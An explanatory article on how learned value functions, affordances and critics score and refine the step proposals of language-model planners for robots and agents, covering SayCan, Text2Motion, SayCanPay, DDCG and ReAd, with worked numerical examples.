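# How learned value functions score and refine the plans of language models

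## What is a language-model planner, and what is a value function?

A language-model planner is a large language model that takes an instruction and proposes high-level steps for carrying it out, while another component (a robot's motor skills, a web browser, a command shell) performs them. If someone asks a kitchen robot with such a planner to clean up a spilled drink, the planner may propose using a vacuum cleaner. That is reasonable advice for a person, but it doesn't help a robot that has no vacuum cleaner or cannot operate one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the SayCan robot system, gives this example and attributes the problem to the language model never having observed the consequences of what it writes. The model lacks what researchers call grounding, which means tying the planner's proposals to what is possible and useful in the actual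 environment.

A value function estimates how much success to expect from a given point onward. People usually fit it to records of what happened after similar steps. A good value function gives "use the vacuum" a low score before the robot goes looking for a vacuum.

Planners have improved a lot since 2022, though unevenly. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten current vision-language models (language models that also accept images) on 157 planning tasks, including household, navigation and science procedures. The best model, OpenAI's Astra, completed 80.3% of them, and the two weakest completed 19.1%.

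A recent model can still fail when an object it needs is missing. In *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models*, Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues (2026) asked a simulated robot for chicken soup with salt, pepper and carrot in a kitchen that had no carrot. The planner was GPT-5.5, and its prompt told it to explore and to halt if the task proved infeasible. It halted properly in 3 of 20 runs, where a proper halt meant first looking everywhere the carrot could have been. It also attempted a subgoal involving the carrot an average of 4.95 times per run. The researchers then added a separate stage in which the same model first gathered images of the kitchen and had to choose between planning, looking further and halting. Proper halts rose to 19 of 20, and the carrot attempts fell to zero. This fix doesn't use a value function, so value functions are not the only remedy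 for poor grounding.

### The planner as a policy

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose actions that earn reward over time. Its standard description of a problem is the Markov decision process, which for the spill looks like this:

- The state $s$ is the situation in which the planner has to choose: a wet floor, a robot by the sink, nothing in its gripper.
- The action $a$ is a step, such as "find a sponge".
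- The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state. After "find a sponge" the robot may be facing a sponge or an empty sink.
- The reward $r(s, a)$ is a number that the environment returns after each step, for instance 1 when the spill is gone and 0 otherwise.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

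A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model already fits this description because it assigns a probability to every text it could write next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the model as the policy of a reinforcement-learning agent, the function that turns feedback into the next action. Here $\mu$ denotes the base planner, which is the planner's behaviour before it receives any value feedback.

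The size of a planner's step, or action, is a design choice. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token could count as an action, but planning calls for a larger unit. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which describes a framework for training agents, defines one action as the entire output of one call to the model. A shell command is then one step, however many tokens it takes to write.

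The state needs similar care. The word "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and a single camera image or web page rarely does. The usual repair is to give the planner the whole interaction so far. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) writes this history as

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

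where each $o$ is an observation. In its web-shopping example the observation is the current page together with the instruction, the action is a text command such as a search or a click on the "buy now" button, and the environment returns the next page, a reward and a signal that tells whether the episode has ended. Even a full history leaves things out. It cannot reveal whether there is a sponge in a drawer that nobody has opened. Strictly, then, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, and a value computed from the history is an average over whatever the drawer might hold.

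For the planner, the component that carries out the steps is part of the environment. *LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) uses a typical division of labour. The language model writes a list of subgoals (go to the potato, pick it up, go to the microwave), and a low-level planner turns each subgoal into primitive movements without access to the instruction. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement hierarchical and contrasts it with end-to-end systems, in which one model maps images and language to movement.

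The division between the two is changing. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model with no training on the task commanded a robot's waypoints directly and succeeded in 92.1% of test episodes on RoboMME, a benchmark for tasks that require memory. The definitions below apply to either arrangement, though the size of a step differs.

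### Return, value and advantage

The return is the total reward from a point onward, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

A reward of 1 that arrives four steps later adds about 0.66 to the return if $\gamma = 0.9$, but adds the full 1 if $\gamma = 1$, however late it arrives.

Nobody knows the return in advance, since it depends on chance and on the planner's later choices. What one can estimate is its expectation. The state value $V^\mu(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the planner $\mu$ continues from there. The action value $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking step $a$ in state $s$ and letting $\mu$ continue afterwards. The two differ only in who picks the next step, so averaging Q over the planner's own choices gives V:

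$$V^\mu(s) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, Q^\mu(s,a).$$

The advantage is the difference between them,

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s),$$

and measures how much better a step is than what the planner would do on average. A critic is a learned model that estimates V, Q or A. It is not the same thing as a language-model judge, which comments on a plan or picks a favourite. A judge may be right, but nothing ties its verdict to an expected return.

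In the spill example, suppose the reward is 1 if the floor is dry when the episode ends and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Every value is then a probability of success. Suppose also that the planner considers only three possible steps, though a real planner could write any number of others. The arithmetic below uses invented figures.

| Step | Probability under μ | Q | Probability × Q | Advantage | Probability × advantage |
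|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "use the vacuum" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | +0.45 | +0.135 |
| "go to the table" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.010 |
| Total | 1.0 | | V = 0.35 | | 0 |

The planner dries the floor about 35 times in 100 on its own. If someone makes "find a sponge" its next step and then lets it carry on, it succeeds 80 times in 100. The Q value of looking for the missing vacuum is low but not zero, because the robot can give up the search and try something else in the remaining time.

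The zero in the last column holds for any numbers. Averaging Q over the planner's choices gives V, and subtracting V leaves nothing:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, A^\mu(s,a) = V^\mu(s) - V^\mu(s) = 0.$$

The advantage scores a step against the average of the steps the planner might take at the same point, weighted by how often it takes each one. A planner therefore cannot have only good steps by this measure. If one step has a positive advantage, another step that it sometimes takes at that point has a negative one.

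An advantage estimate is always relative to a particular planner. Suppose the planner improves at this one choice, so that its probabilities become 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and everything after the choice stays the same. V rises to 0.74. The advantage of "find a sponge" shrinks from +0.45 to +0.06, and that of "go to the table" drops from −0.05 to −0.44, although both steps lead to the same outcomes as before. A critic that learned from an older or weaker planner may still rank the steps correctly, but it will measure their advantages from the wrong baseline.

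### Reward, value, affordance and imitation score

All four of these are numbers that one can attach to a step, and papers on planning do not always keep them apart.

A step's reward measures only its immediate result, while its value also includes the rewards expected to follow. In the spill example, each of the three steps earns a reward of 0 because none of them dries the floor, so the immediate reward cannot rank them, but value can. Reward and value are the same only when nothing follows. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training of chatbots on human preferences as this special case: the model sees one prompt, gives one response, and the episode ends. A model that scores finished answers therefore doesn't need to predict what comes next, but a planner's critic does.

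An affordance is the probability that a skill will succeed if the robot starts it now. The robot might reach the table 95 times in 100, but "go to the table" would still have a value of only 0.3, because reaching the table does not itself dry anything. Huang and colleagues recorded a case in which an action succeeded without completing the task. In a simulated bathroom, a DeepSeek model had the soap cleaned and placed in the bathtub. The task required the soap to be in the tub's basin, which the simulator treats as a separate object, so the run ended with only one of three goal conditions met.

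A planner can also choose the right step when the robot lacks the skill to carry it out reliably. *LogLook* (2026), a study of planners on RoboMME, included a task that required the robot to insert a peg. The learned low-level controller succeeded in 9 of 50 episodes even when the simulator supplied the correct subgoals, so a planner that chose better subgoals would not have helped. A value function trained with that controller should give "insert the peg" a low score, and the score would be accurate, because Q measures what the whole system achieves rather than how sensible a step sounds.

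An affordance is also a value function, but for a single skill rather than the whole task. Ahn and colleagues point out that if the reward is 1 when a skill succeeds and 0 when it fails, without discounting, the expected return of running the skill is its probability of success. The skill's reward might be for getting hold of the sponge, while the task's reward is for getting rid of the spill. When a "value function" appears in a paper on robot planning, the reader has to check the reward to see which kind it is.

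An imitation score measures how closely a step resembles what an expert would have chosen. The planner's own probability for a step is a rough imitation score, because pretraining fits a language model to text that people wrote. The survey of agentic reinforcement learning classes pretraining as behaviour cloning, which means copying recorded behaviour. Further training on expert demonstrations brings the planner's choices closer to the experts', but it still doesn't account for a step's consequences. The score will be high for a step that suits an expert with a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot has none, and low for a workable step that no expert ever needed. This matters less when the experts' situation is close to the robot's, and copying them would work well if they had the same kitchen and the same body.

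*SayCanPay* (2023), an early system, estimates several of these quantities separately. The language model proposes candidate steps with their probabilities (Say), one trained model estimates whether each step is feasible (Can), and another estimates its payoff (Pay). The system combines all three scores to pick the next action. In the spill example, "use the vacuum" scores well on Say but badly on Can, while "go to the table" scores well on Can but poorly on Pay.

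### Finding out by trying, or by thinking again

A planner would not need a critic if it could easily try a step and see the result, or reliably check its own work. People have built planners on both ideas, and both help to a limited extent.

Song and colleagues took the first route. Their system called the language model again only when a subgoal failed or took too long. In their illustration, a robot wanders about without finding a potato. The system adds the objects seen so far, including a fridge, to the prompt, and the new plan sends the robot to look in the fridge. This grounds the plan directly, without training a value function. But the robot has to waste steps before it gets the new plan, and some steps have worse consequences than lost time. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that is told to put knives in a dishwasher that does not exist,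 and that may end up leaving them in an empty cabinet.

Trial and error uses a lot of resources in software as well as in hardware. On Huang and colleagues' planning tasks, Astra used 55.5% of its tokens on failed attempts, though most of those tokens came from one benchmark with very long episodes. Another model, Gemini 4, used 1.95 million tokens over 73 rounds searching for a plant it never found.

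The feedback can also contain too little information. An error message identifies the step that broke, but a different step may be the reason the plan fails. In the same study, feedback led the model to fix its code but usually not its plan. Of the 65 episodes of a robot manipulation benchmark that contained a code error, 62 later had code that ran, but only three of those 62 ended with the task completed.

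Reflection, in which the model reviews its own answer, requires no action but adds no new facts about the room. When Qwen-27B, an open-weight model, reviewed its answers to 18 questions about spatial relations, it corrected one wrong answer and changed two right answers to wrong ones. With a cropped image, it corrected two and made four right answers wrong. The sample is small, and Qwen-27B is far from the strongest model in the study. Reflection did better on errors that are visible in the answer itself. In a related test, self-review moved all six boxes that had gone outside the image back inside it, though none then overlapped the target closely enough to pass.

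Chakraborty and colleagues tested a version with more helpful feedback, which named the objects that the model had made up. They gave models tasks in scenes that contained none of the objects the task required, so the right response was to produce no plan. For Gemma-2-9b, a small model from 2024, 52.6% of the objects it mentioned were absent from the scene, and the figure was still 38.2% after the feedback. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 38.5% to 17.2%. These results suggest that telling a model about its mistake doesn't ensure that it can plan around it. They don't establish a fixed limit on language models, since some larger models in the study rarely made the error even before feedback (Gemini 2.0 Flash was at 6.0%).

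The problem is worse with several robots, because neither a failed attempt nor a round of reflection shows whose action was at fault. *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to motivate ReAd, a method that treats the planner as a policy and has a critic score its proposals.

### What a value estimate is for

A critic produces its estimate before the agent acts. It still has to learn from trial and error, but the same past attempts can inform many later decisions. There are four ways to use a trained critic's estimates.

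- **Weight the planner's choice.** Multiplying each probability by its Q value gives 0.05 for the vacuum, 0.24 for the sponge and 0.06 for the table, so the sponge overtakes the vacuum; SayCan does this with affordances in place of Q.
- **Prompt a rewrite.** The vacuum's advantage of −0.25 falls below a threshold, and the system asks the planner for a different step before the robot acts, as in ReAd.
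- **Select among candidates.** The system samples several steps from the planner and runs the one with the highest score, which will be "find a sponge" provided that the planner came up with it at least once.
- **Train the planner.** An update to the model's weights makes steps with positive advantage more likely and steps with negative advantage less likely, so that next time the planner proposes the sponge unprompted.

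Rewriting and selecting require only the planner's text, so they are practical with closed commercial models, whose owners may expose neither the weights nor the probabilities.

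## How can a value function tell the planner which steps are possible?

SayCan, a 2022 robot system, multiplies the language model's probability for each step by the step's affordance, which is a value function's estimate of the robot's chance of carrying out that step. The robot then takes the step with the highest product.

### How SayCan picks a step

The robot starts with a fixed list of skills. Each skill has a control policy that moves the robot, a short description such as "find a sponge", and an affordance function. Given an instruction, the system runs a loop:

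1. It writes the instruction into a prompt in the form of a conversation, in which the user asks how the robot would do something and the robot answers with a numbered list.
2. For every skill on the list, the language model computes the probability that the skill's description comes next in the robot's answer. The model only scores these fixed texts and writes nothing of its own, so it cannot propose a skill that the robot lacks.
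3. The affordance functions estimate each skill's chance of success in the current state.
4. The system multiplies the two numbers for each skill, and the robot runs the skill with the highest product.
5. The system adds that skill's description to the robot's answer and starts again from step 2, until "done" gets the highest score.

If $i$ is the instruction, $\ell_\pi$ the description of skill $\pi$, and $c_\pi$ the event that the skill succeeds, the choice is

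$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i).$$

In the spill example, suppose the affordances are 0.05 for the vacuum, 0.9 for the sponge and 0.95 for the table. The last column repeats the weighting by Q for comparison.

| Step | Probability under μ | Affordance | Probability × affordance | Probability × Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "use the vacuum" | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
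| "find a sponge" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| "go to the table" | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The sponge scores highest either way, but "go to the table" is a fairly close second under affordances because it is so easy to carry out. In SayCan, only the language model's score reflects whether a workable step helps. If the model had given the table 0.3 and the sponge 0.2, the products would be 0.285 and 0.18, and the robot would go to the table. Weighting by Q would still favour the sponge, by 0.16 to 0.09.

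Ahn and colleagues derive the product from two assumptions, one of which is that a failed skill makes no progress on the instruction. This is roughly true when a robot looks for a sponge and doesn't find one. But a robot that drops a glass has set the task back, and the formula treats that setback as zero progress.

The other assumption is that a skill that succeeds makes progress with a probability equal to the language model's score. This is harder to accept, since the score is the probability of a piece of text. The researchers found that a misspelling, or "a" in place of "an", could distort it, and that a prompt with too many examples about apples biased the scores towards apples. In a text-only simulation, the share of correct plans that also ended with "done" rose from 10% with no examples in the prompt to 64% with one and 88% with 17. Only the ranking of the skills matters, so a distortion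 that affected them all equally would do no harm, but these distortions affect some skills more than others.

### From raw values to probabilities

Ahn and colleagues trained the value functions by reinforcement learning in a simulator whose images they altered to look more like real ones. They used temporal-difference learning, which fits the estimate at each moment to the reward plus the estimate at the next moment, so a success at the end gradually raises the estimates for the states that led to it. A single network covered many skills, with the skill's description as one of its inputs. To score a skill in state $s$, the system searched for the motor command with the highest Q value and used that value as the score, $v(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$.

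With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, $v(s)$ should already be a probability, but in practice it needed calibration. For picking things up, the trained values sat near 0.2 when the skill was impossible and near 0.5 when it succeeded, so the researchers stretched that range to run from 0 to 1:

$$p_{\text{pick}} = \frac{v - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2}, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1.}$$

A raw value of 0.35 becomes 0.5. This makes the score comparable with those of other skills, but a score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the robot succeeds half the time. Checking that would require comparing the scores with observed success rates.

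Of the skills in the main experiments, only picking up used a learned value function. The other affordances came from rules. The affordance for going somewhere depended on the distance. The affordance for putting an object down was always 1, on the assumption that a language model would place this step after picking something up. "Done" had a fixed affordance of 0.1, so that the robot would stop when no other skill looked feasible. Another rule kept the robot from repeating a skill it had just completed, such as driving to a table it was already facing.

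SayCan's value function estimated the chance of success for a policy that the robot didn't run. The values came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the robot ran one trained to copy demonstrations, because it succeeded more often. The values could still distinguish a counter with an apple on it from an empty one, which was most of what SayCan needed.

### What the kitchen tests found

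The researchers gave a one-armed mobile robot 101 instructions, first in a mock kitchen where it had learned its skills and then in a real office kitchen. The language model was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. A plan counted as correct if two of three people agreed that the chosen skills would fulfil the instruction. Three people also judged, by the same rule, whether the robot had done what was asked.

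Two comparison systems had no value functions. One ran whichever skill the language model scored highest. The other let the model write each step freely and then matched the text to the skill with the closest meaning. These are the shares of correct plans, with SayCan's taken from the mock kitchen:

| Type of instruction | Number | SayCan | Highest language score | Free generation, then matching |
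|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the current state | 11 | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| One skill | 15 | 100% | 73% | 87% |
| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| Every step spelled out | 15 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| All 101, including types not shown | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |

Adding value functions to the system that used language scores alone cut its planning errors from 33% to 16%. The gain over free generation was smaller, ten percentage points, so some of the language-score system's errors probably came from how it used the model rather than from a lack of information about the kitchen.

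The largest gain, from 18% to 64%, was on instructions that depend on the current state, such as a request to put a can on the counter when the robot may or may not already be holding it. Affordances added nothing when the user had already spelled out the steps. The percentages represent only two and seven instructions out of 11, but the pattern across instruction types is what one would expect if affordances supply information about the scene.

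The language model was just as necessary. A control policy given the whole instruction completed none of the 101 instructions, and a system that matched each instruction to the nearest known command completed 9%.

Carrying out the plans was harder than choosing them. The robot fulfilled 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60% in the real one, where 81% of its plans were correct. The gap was widest for the added skills of opening and closing drawers. The robot planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only 33% of them. The affordance for these skills was another rule, which treated them all as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer. A value function trained on the robot's attempts could have shown that it often failed to open the drawer far enough.

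Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances, though these shares are based on only about 16 failed plans. On long tasks the model often stopped early, for instance after bringing one of two requested objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Replacing PaLM with a weaker model, FLAN, cut the share of correct plans from 84% to 70% overall, but the share for state-dependent instructions stayed at 64%. This fits the researchers' report that most failures on those instructions came from incorrect affordance estimates for the scene.

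### Checking a whole sequence

SayCan chooses one step at a time, but a step can succeed in a way that spoils the next one. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to use a hook to pull a box within reach. The robot can grip the hook in many ways, but only some of them allow it to pull the box. As an invented example, suppose one grip succeeds 95% of the time but gives the pull only a 20% chance of success, while a more awkward grip succeeds 80% of the time and gives the pull a 90% chance. A system that considers only the current skill chooses the first grip, and both skills succeed 19% of the time. With the awkward grip, both would succeed 72% of the time.

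Text2Motion makes this comparison before the robot moves. Each skill has a Q-function for its own success, a learned model that predicts the state it will leave behind, and adjustable parameters such as the grasp position. For a sequence of $H$ skills, the system searches for the parameters $a_1, \ldots, a_H$ that maximise the estimated chance that every skill succeeds:

$$p(\text{all succeed}) \approx \prod_{t=1}^{H} Q^{\pi_t}(s_t, a_t).$$

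The system predicts every state after the first. The language model first writes several complete sequences, and the system keeps those whose predicted outcome meets the goal and picks the one most likely to succeed. If none qualifies, the system adds the single step with the highest product of the language model's score and the Q value, then asks the model for complete sequences again from the predicted state.

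Lin and colleagues also changed how the planner decides when to stop. SayCan scores a "stop" skill, which causes many of its errors on long tasks. In their method, the language model translates the instruction into conditions that a program can check, such as two boxes being on the rack, and planning stops when a predicted state satisfies them. In a direct comparison, this raised the success rate by 10% over scoring a "stop" skill.

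Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time on six table-top tasks with ten random layouts each, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners that the researchers rebuilt with the same skills. The rebuilt planners often completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals and then got stuck, as one would expect if an early choice had ruled out a later step. Lin and colleagues designed the tasks so that steps constrain each other, and the gap shows how much lookahead matters in such cases. It would probably be smaller on ordinary fetching and carrying.

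Multiplying Q values over a sequence can give a bad plan a high score if a single estimate is far too high. For example, a Q-function may give a high value to putting down a dish that the robot isn't holding, because its training data didn't include that situation. Text2Motion therefore trains several Q-functions for each skill and rejects a plan if their estimates differ too much for any step.

Lookahead does not solve the problem of recovering from a failed skill. SayCan adds each chosen skill to the prompt whether or not it succeeded. If the robot fails to grasp the sponge, the prompt still implies that it has one, and the affordance of putting the sponge down is still 1. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not easily react when a skill fails despite a high value. A follow-up system, Inner Monologue, added success reports and scene descriptions to the prompt. Lin and colleagues'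 version of it did about as well as SayCan on their tasks, so feedback alone was not enough where steps depended on each other. Text2Motion adjusts its grasps and placements after each skill, but does not ask the language model for a new sequence of skills.

### Adding an estimate of payoff

*SayCanPay* uses a payoff score (Pay) to address the other weakness in the spill example, the high score of "go to the table". It multiplies Pay by the language model's probability and the feasibility score (Can), and it can keep several partial plans at once instead of committing to the best next step.

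Both scores come from small language models trained on expert plans, 400 to 800 for each environment. In Pay's training data, the last step of a successful plan has a target of 1, and each earlier step's target is the next step's target multiplied by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.6, the last three steps have targets of 0.36, 0.6 and 1. Steps taken from other plans have a target of 0. Pay thus learns roughly how close an expert would be to finishing after a given step, so its scores may be too high for a less capable planner. Learning values from the planner's own attempts, including failures, avoids this mismatch.

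The Can model learns to pick out the expert's next step from a set that also contains steps from other moments and other plans. Its name is slightly misleading, because some of those other steps may also have been feasible. Its score therefore reflects partly whether a step is possible and partly whether it resembles what the expert would do.

In BabyAI, a grid world where an agent fetches objects from locked rooms, the open-weight model Vicuna succeeded in 62 of 100 tasks when it chose each step by its own probabilities. Adding Can raised this to 81, and adding Pay raised it to 88. In VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, the figures were 32, 49 and 52. Can, the feasibility score, accounted for most of the improvement in both. Pay also made plans shorter. In VirtualHome, it raised the number of plans that succeeded in as few steps as the expert's plan from 23 to 29.

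The scores can only rank the steps that the language model proposes. When the researchers made sure that the right step was always among the candidates, success on a Tower of Hanoi task rose from 50 to 92. In VirtualHome it rose only from 52 to 64, so the scores there still often ranked another step above the right one.

The results were much worse in a test with unfamiliar objects. The task was to put coloured blocks in bowls, and the new versions had colours or numbers of blocks that were not in the scoring models' training data. When the system kept several partial plans, the language model Flan-T5 solved 96 of 100 alone, but only 22 with Can and 24 with Can and Pay together. On familiar versions, it solved 98 in all three cases. The problem was coverage, meaning how well a critic's training data represent the situations it later scores. Flan-T5 could handle the new blocks but the critics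 could not, and their scores had enough weight in the product to outweigh the language model's.

### Separate critics for feasibility and quality

A product also hides the reason for a low score. "Use the vacuum" and "go to the table" are both poor steps, but the planner needs a different tool to fix the first and a different idea to fix the second. *DDCG* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem signal confounding and argues that it makes plans hard to correct. Its feasibility critic judges whether a step obeys the physical rules of the environment, and its quality critic judges how much a feasible step contributes to the task. The planner receives the two verdicts separately, which matters most if it will rewrite the step. The paper reports that in VirtualHome this significantly improved both the success rate and the share of plans that could run, without changing the language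 model's weights.

Feasibility here is a hard limit, whereas SayCan multiplies it by the language model's score. In SayCan, a step with a low affordance can still win if the language model scores it highly enough, but a hard limit excludes it. If the feasibility critic wrongly rejects "find a sponge", the planner can't choose that step, however high its quality score. Critics that failed on unfamiliar blocks, as SayCanPay's did, would be a poor basis for such a limit.

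### What current robot planners use

All of these systems choose from a known set of skills or actions. Many newer robots replace the set with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movement. Liang and colleagues trace the idea to RT-2, a system that represented movements as tokens so that a vision-language model could output them. With such a model, the planner can phrase a step in any words. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, one model plans and sends a written instruction for each step to a second model that moves the robot (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), published in November, describes the latest of Google's movement models.

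Without a fixed list of skills, it is unclear which skills to train affordance functions for, and the planner now does much of the checking itself. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a planner that calls movement models as tools and watches continuous video of the robot at work. It detects spills and slips and can retry a failed step without restarting the task. This addresses SayCan's difficulty with recovery more directly than Text2Motion or SayCanPay did. Hansen and Xu do not describe a separate value function that scores each step before it starts, although one of their safety tests checks whether the planner can judge what is physically feasible.

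The planner also estimates how far a task has progressed, in five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, more often than the other leading models in the comparison. Progress differs from value, though, because a robot that has wiped most of the floor and then dropped the sponge out of reach is in the top band but may have almost no chance of finishing.

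## How is a value function learned from a planner's own attempts?

SayCanPay's payoff model learned from expert plans, so its scores reflect how an expert would continue. To estimate how well a step works for a particular planner, researchers let that planner attempt tasks and fit a critic to the records of those attempts. The planner stays fixed throughout. A record usually contains each state, the step taken there, the reward and the next state. Methods differ mainly in the target, the number or ranking that the critic learns to reproduce.

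### Averaging observed returns

The simplest target is the return that followed the step. Suppose the planner chose "find a sponge" in the same state in five attempts, and the floor was dry at the end of four of them. The returns average 0.8, which is an estimate of Q. Estimating a value from complete outcomes in this way is known as Monte Carlo estimation. If $R(s,a)$ is an observed return and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of records, the training loss is the squared error:

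$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(R(s,a) - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2\right].$$

For a single state and step, predicting the mean of the returns minimises this loss, so the critic learns the expected return. The same state rarely occurs twice, so the critic is a neural network, which can generalise from one state to similar ones.

ReAd, the method for teams of robots, uses this approach. Zhang and colleagues had a language model plan for two or three simulated robot arms that swept up cubes, made sandwiches or sorted blocks. Sweeping up a correct cube could earn a reward of 1. The critic uses BERT, an older language model whose weights stay frozen, to turn descriptions of the robots and their proposed steps into vectors. A small network with one hidden layer combines these vectors with the simulator's variables and outputs Q.

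The amount of data needed depended on the task. About 60 attempts were enough for each sandwich recipe, while the sweeping task needed about 70 at its easiest level and 1,400 at its hardest. Collecting the data for the robot-arm tasks used 7 million tokens. Planning with the trained critic during evaluation used another 6 to 9 million, so data collection accounted for a large part of the tokens used.

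Monte Carlo targets are noisy because a return depends on everything that happens after the step, including bad luck and later mistakes. If a step's true chance of success is 0.8, the average of 100 independent attempts has a standard error of 0.04, and the average of five has a standard error of about 0.18. An error that large can easily hide the difference between two reasonable steps.

### Using a wait to find the baseline

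Calculating an advantage also requires V. Getting V from Q means averaging Q over every step the planner might propose, weighted by probabilities that may be unavailable for a closed commercial model. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every robot can wait, and that if all of them wait, nothing changes and they earn no reward.

Write $w$ for the step in which everyone waits. The general relation between Q and V is

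$$Q^\mu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^\mu(s')\right].$$

For $w$, the reward is 0 and the next state $s'$ is the same as $s$, so $Q^\mu(s,w) = \gamma V^\mu(s)$. Dividing by $\gamma$ gives V, and the advantage becomes

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,Q^\mu(s,w).$$

Two queries to the critic are enough to compute the advantage of a joint step. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and waiting has a Q value of 0.45, then V is $0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5$, and a joint step with a Q value of 0.6 has an advantage of $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$.

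The assumption is reasonable for cubes on a table, which stay where they are. It fails in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game that the researchers also used. Two agents put ingredients in a pot, let the soup cook and then deliver it. Zhang and colleagues set the cooking time to two timesteps, and the soup keeps cooking even when an agent chooses "stay".

For example, suppose that delivering the soup earns 1, that $\gamma = 0.9$, and that the soup needs two more timesteps. Once it is ready, delivery takes three steps, and the reward comes with the last one. Both agents are already in position, and the planner always has them stay until the soup is ready. The value of the current state is $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. Staying has the same Q value because the planner would do it anyway, so its true advantage is 0. The shortcut divides 0.656 by 0.9 to get a baseline of 0.729, which is the value of the next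 state, when the soup is closer to ready. Staying therefore scores −0.073, although it is the right choice.

The error in the baseline is the amount by which waiting changes the value of the situation:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}Q^\mu(s,w) - V^\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[V^\mu(s'_w)\right] - V^\mu(s),$$

where $s'_w$ is the state after everyone waits, and the wait itself earns nothing. The error is the same for every step in a given state, so the ranking of the steps doesn't change, but the zero point does. While soup cooks, all the scores are too low. If a spill spreads while the robots stand still, all the scores are too high, and a step that is worse than average may appear to be better.

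The shortcut always gives a joint wait a negative score if its Q value is positive, because $Q(s,w) - Q(s,w)/\gamma$ is then below zero. That is correct when nothing changes, since waiting only delays the reward, but it rules out what may be the best choice while the soup is cooking. The damage in Overcooked was probably limited, because the soup cooked for only two timesteps and one agent could usually do something useful in the meantime.

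Even on a table top, the assumption about waiting holds only approximately. The experiments allowed 15 steps per attempt for the robot arms and 20 or 25 in Overcooked, so waiting used up part of the limit. The shortcut also relies on an accurate Q value for a step that a good planner rarely takes, so the critic may have few examples of it. Fitting V directly, by predicting the return from the state alone, would avoid the assumption but require a second estimate.

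### Dividing an advantage among robots

A score for a joint step doesn't show which robot should act differently. One version of ReAd scores the robots one at a time, using a result from multi-agent reinforcement learning.

Suppose two robots, Alice and Bob, hold a dustpan and a broom respectively, as in the sweeping task. Alice can go to a yellow cube, which they need to sweep up, or to a pink one, which they don't. Bob can go to the yellow cube or wait. The planner chooses independently for each robot, picking each option half the time. These figures are invented.

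| Alice | Bob | Q | Alice's advantage | Bob's advantage | Joint advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | yellow | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| yellow | wait | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| pink | yellow | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| pink | wait | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The average of the four Q values is V = 0.5. If Alice goes to the yellow cube and Bob has not yet chosen, the expected return is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7. Alice's advantage is therefore 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. If Bob then waits, the expected return falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so his advantage is −0.2. The joint advantage is the sum of the two, 0, so it doesn't show that Alice's choice was good and Bob's was bad.

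In symbols, let $Q^1(s,a^1)$ be the expected return once the first robot has chosen and the planner has yet to choose for the second. Then

$$A(s,a^1,a^2) = \underbrace{Q^1(s,a^1) - V(s)}_{\text{first robot}} + \underbrace{Q(s,a^1,a^2) - Q^1(s,a^1)}_{\text{second robot}}.$$

The two $Q^1$ terms cancel and leave $Q - V$. Each additional robot adds a term of the same kind, and all the intermediate terms cancel. The result is exact for true values, whether or not the robots work independently.

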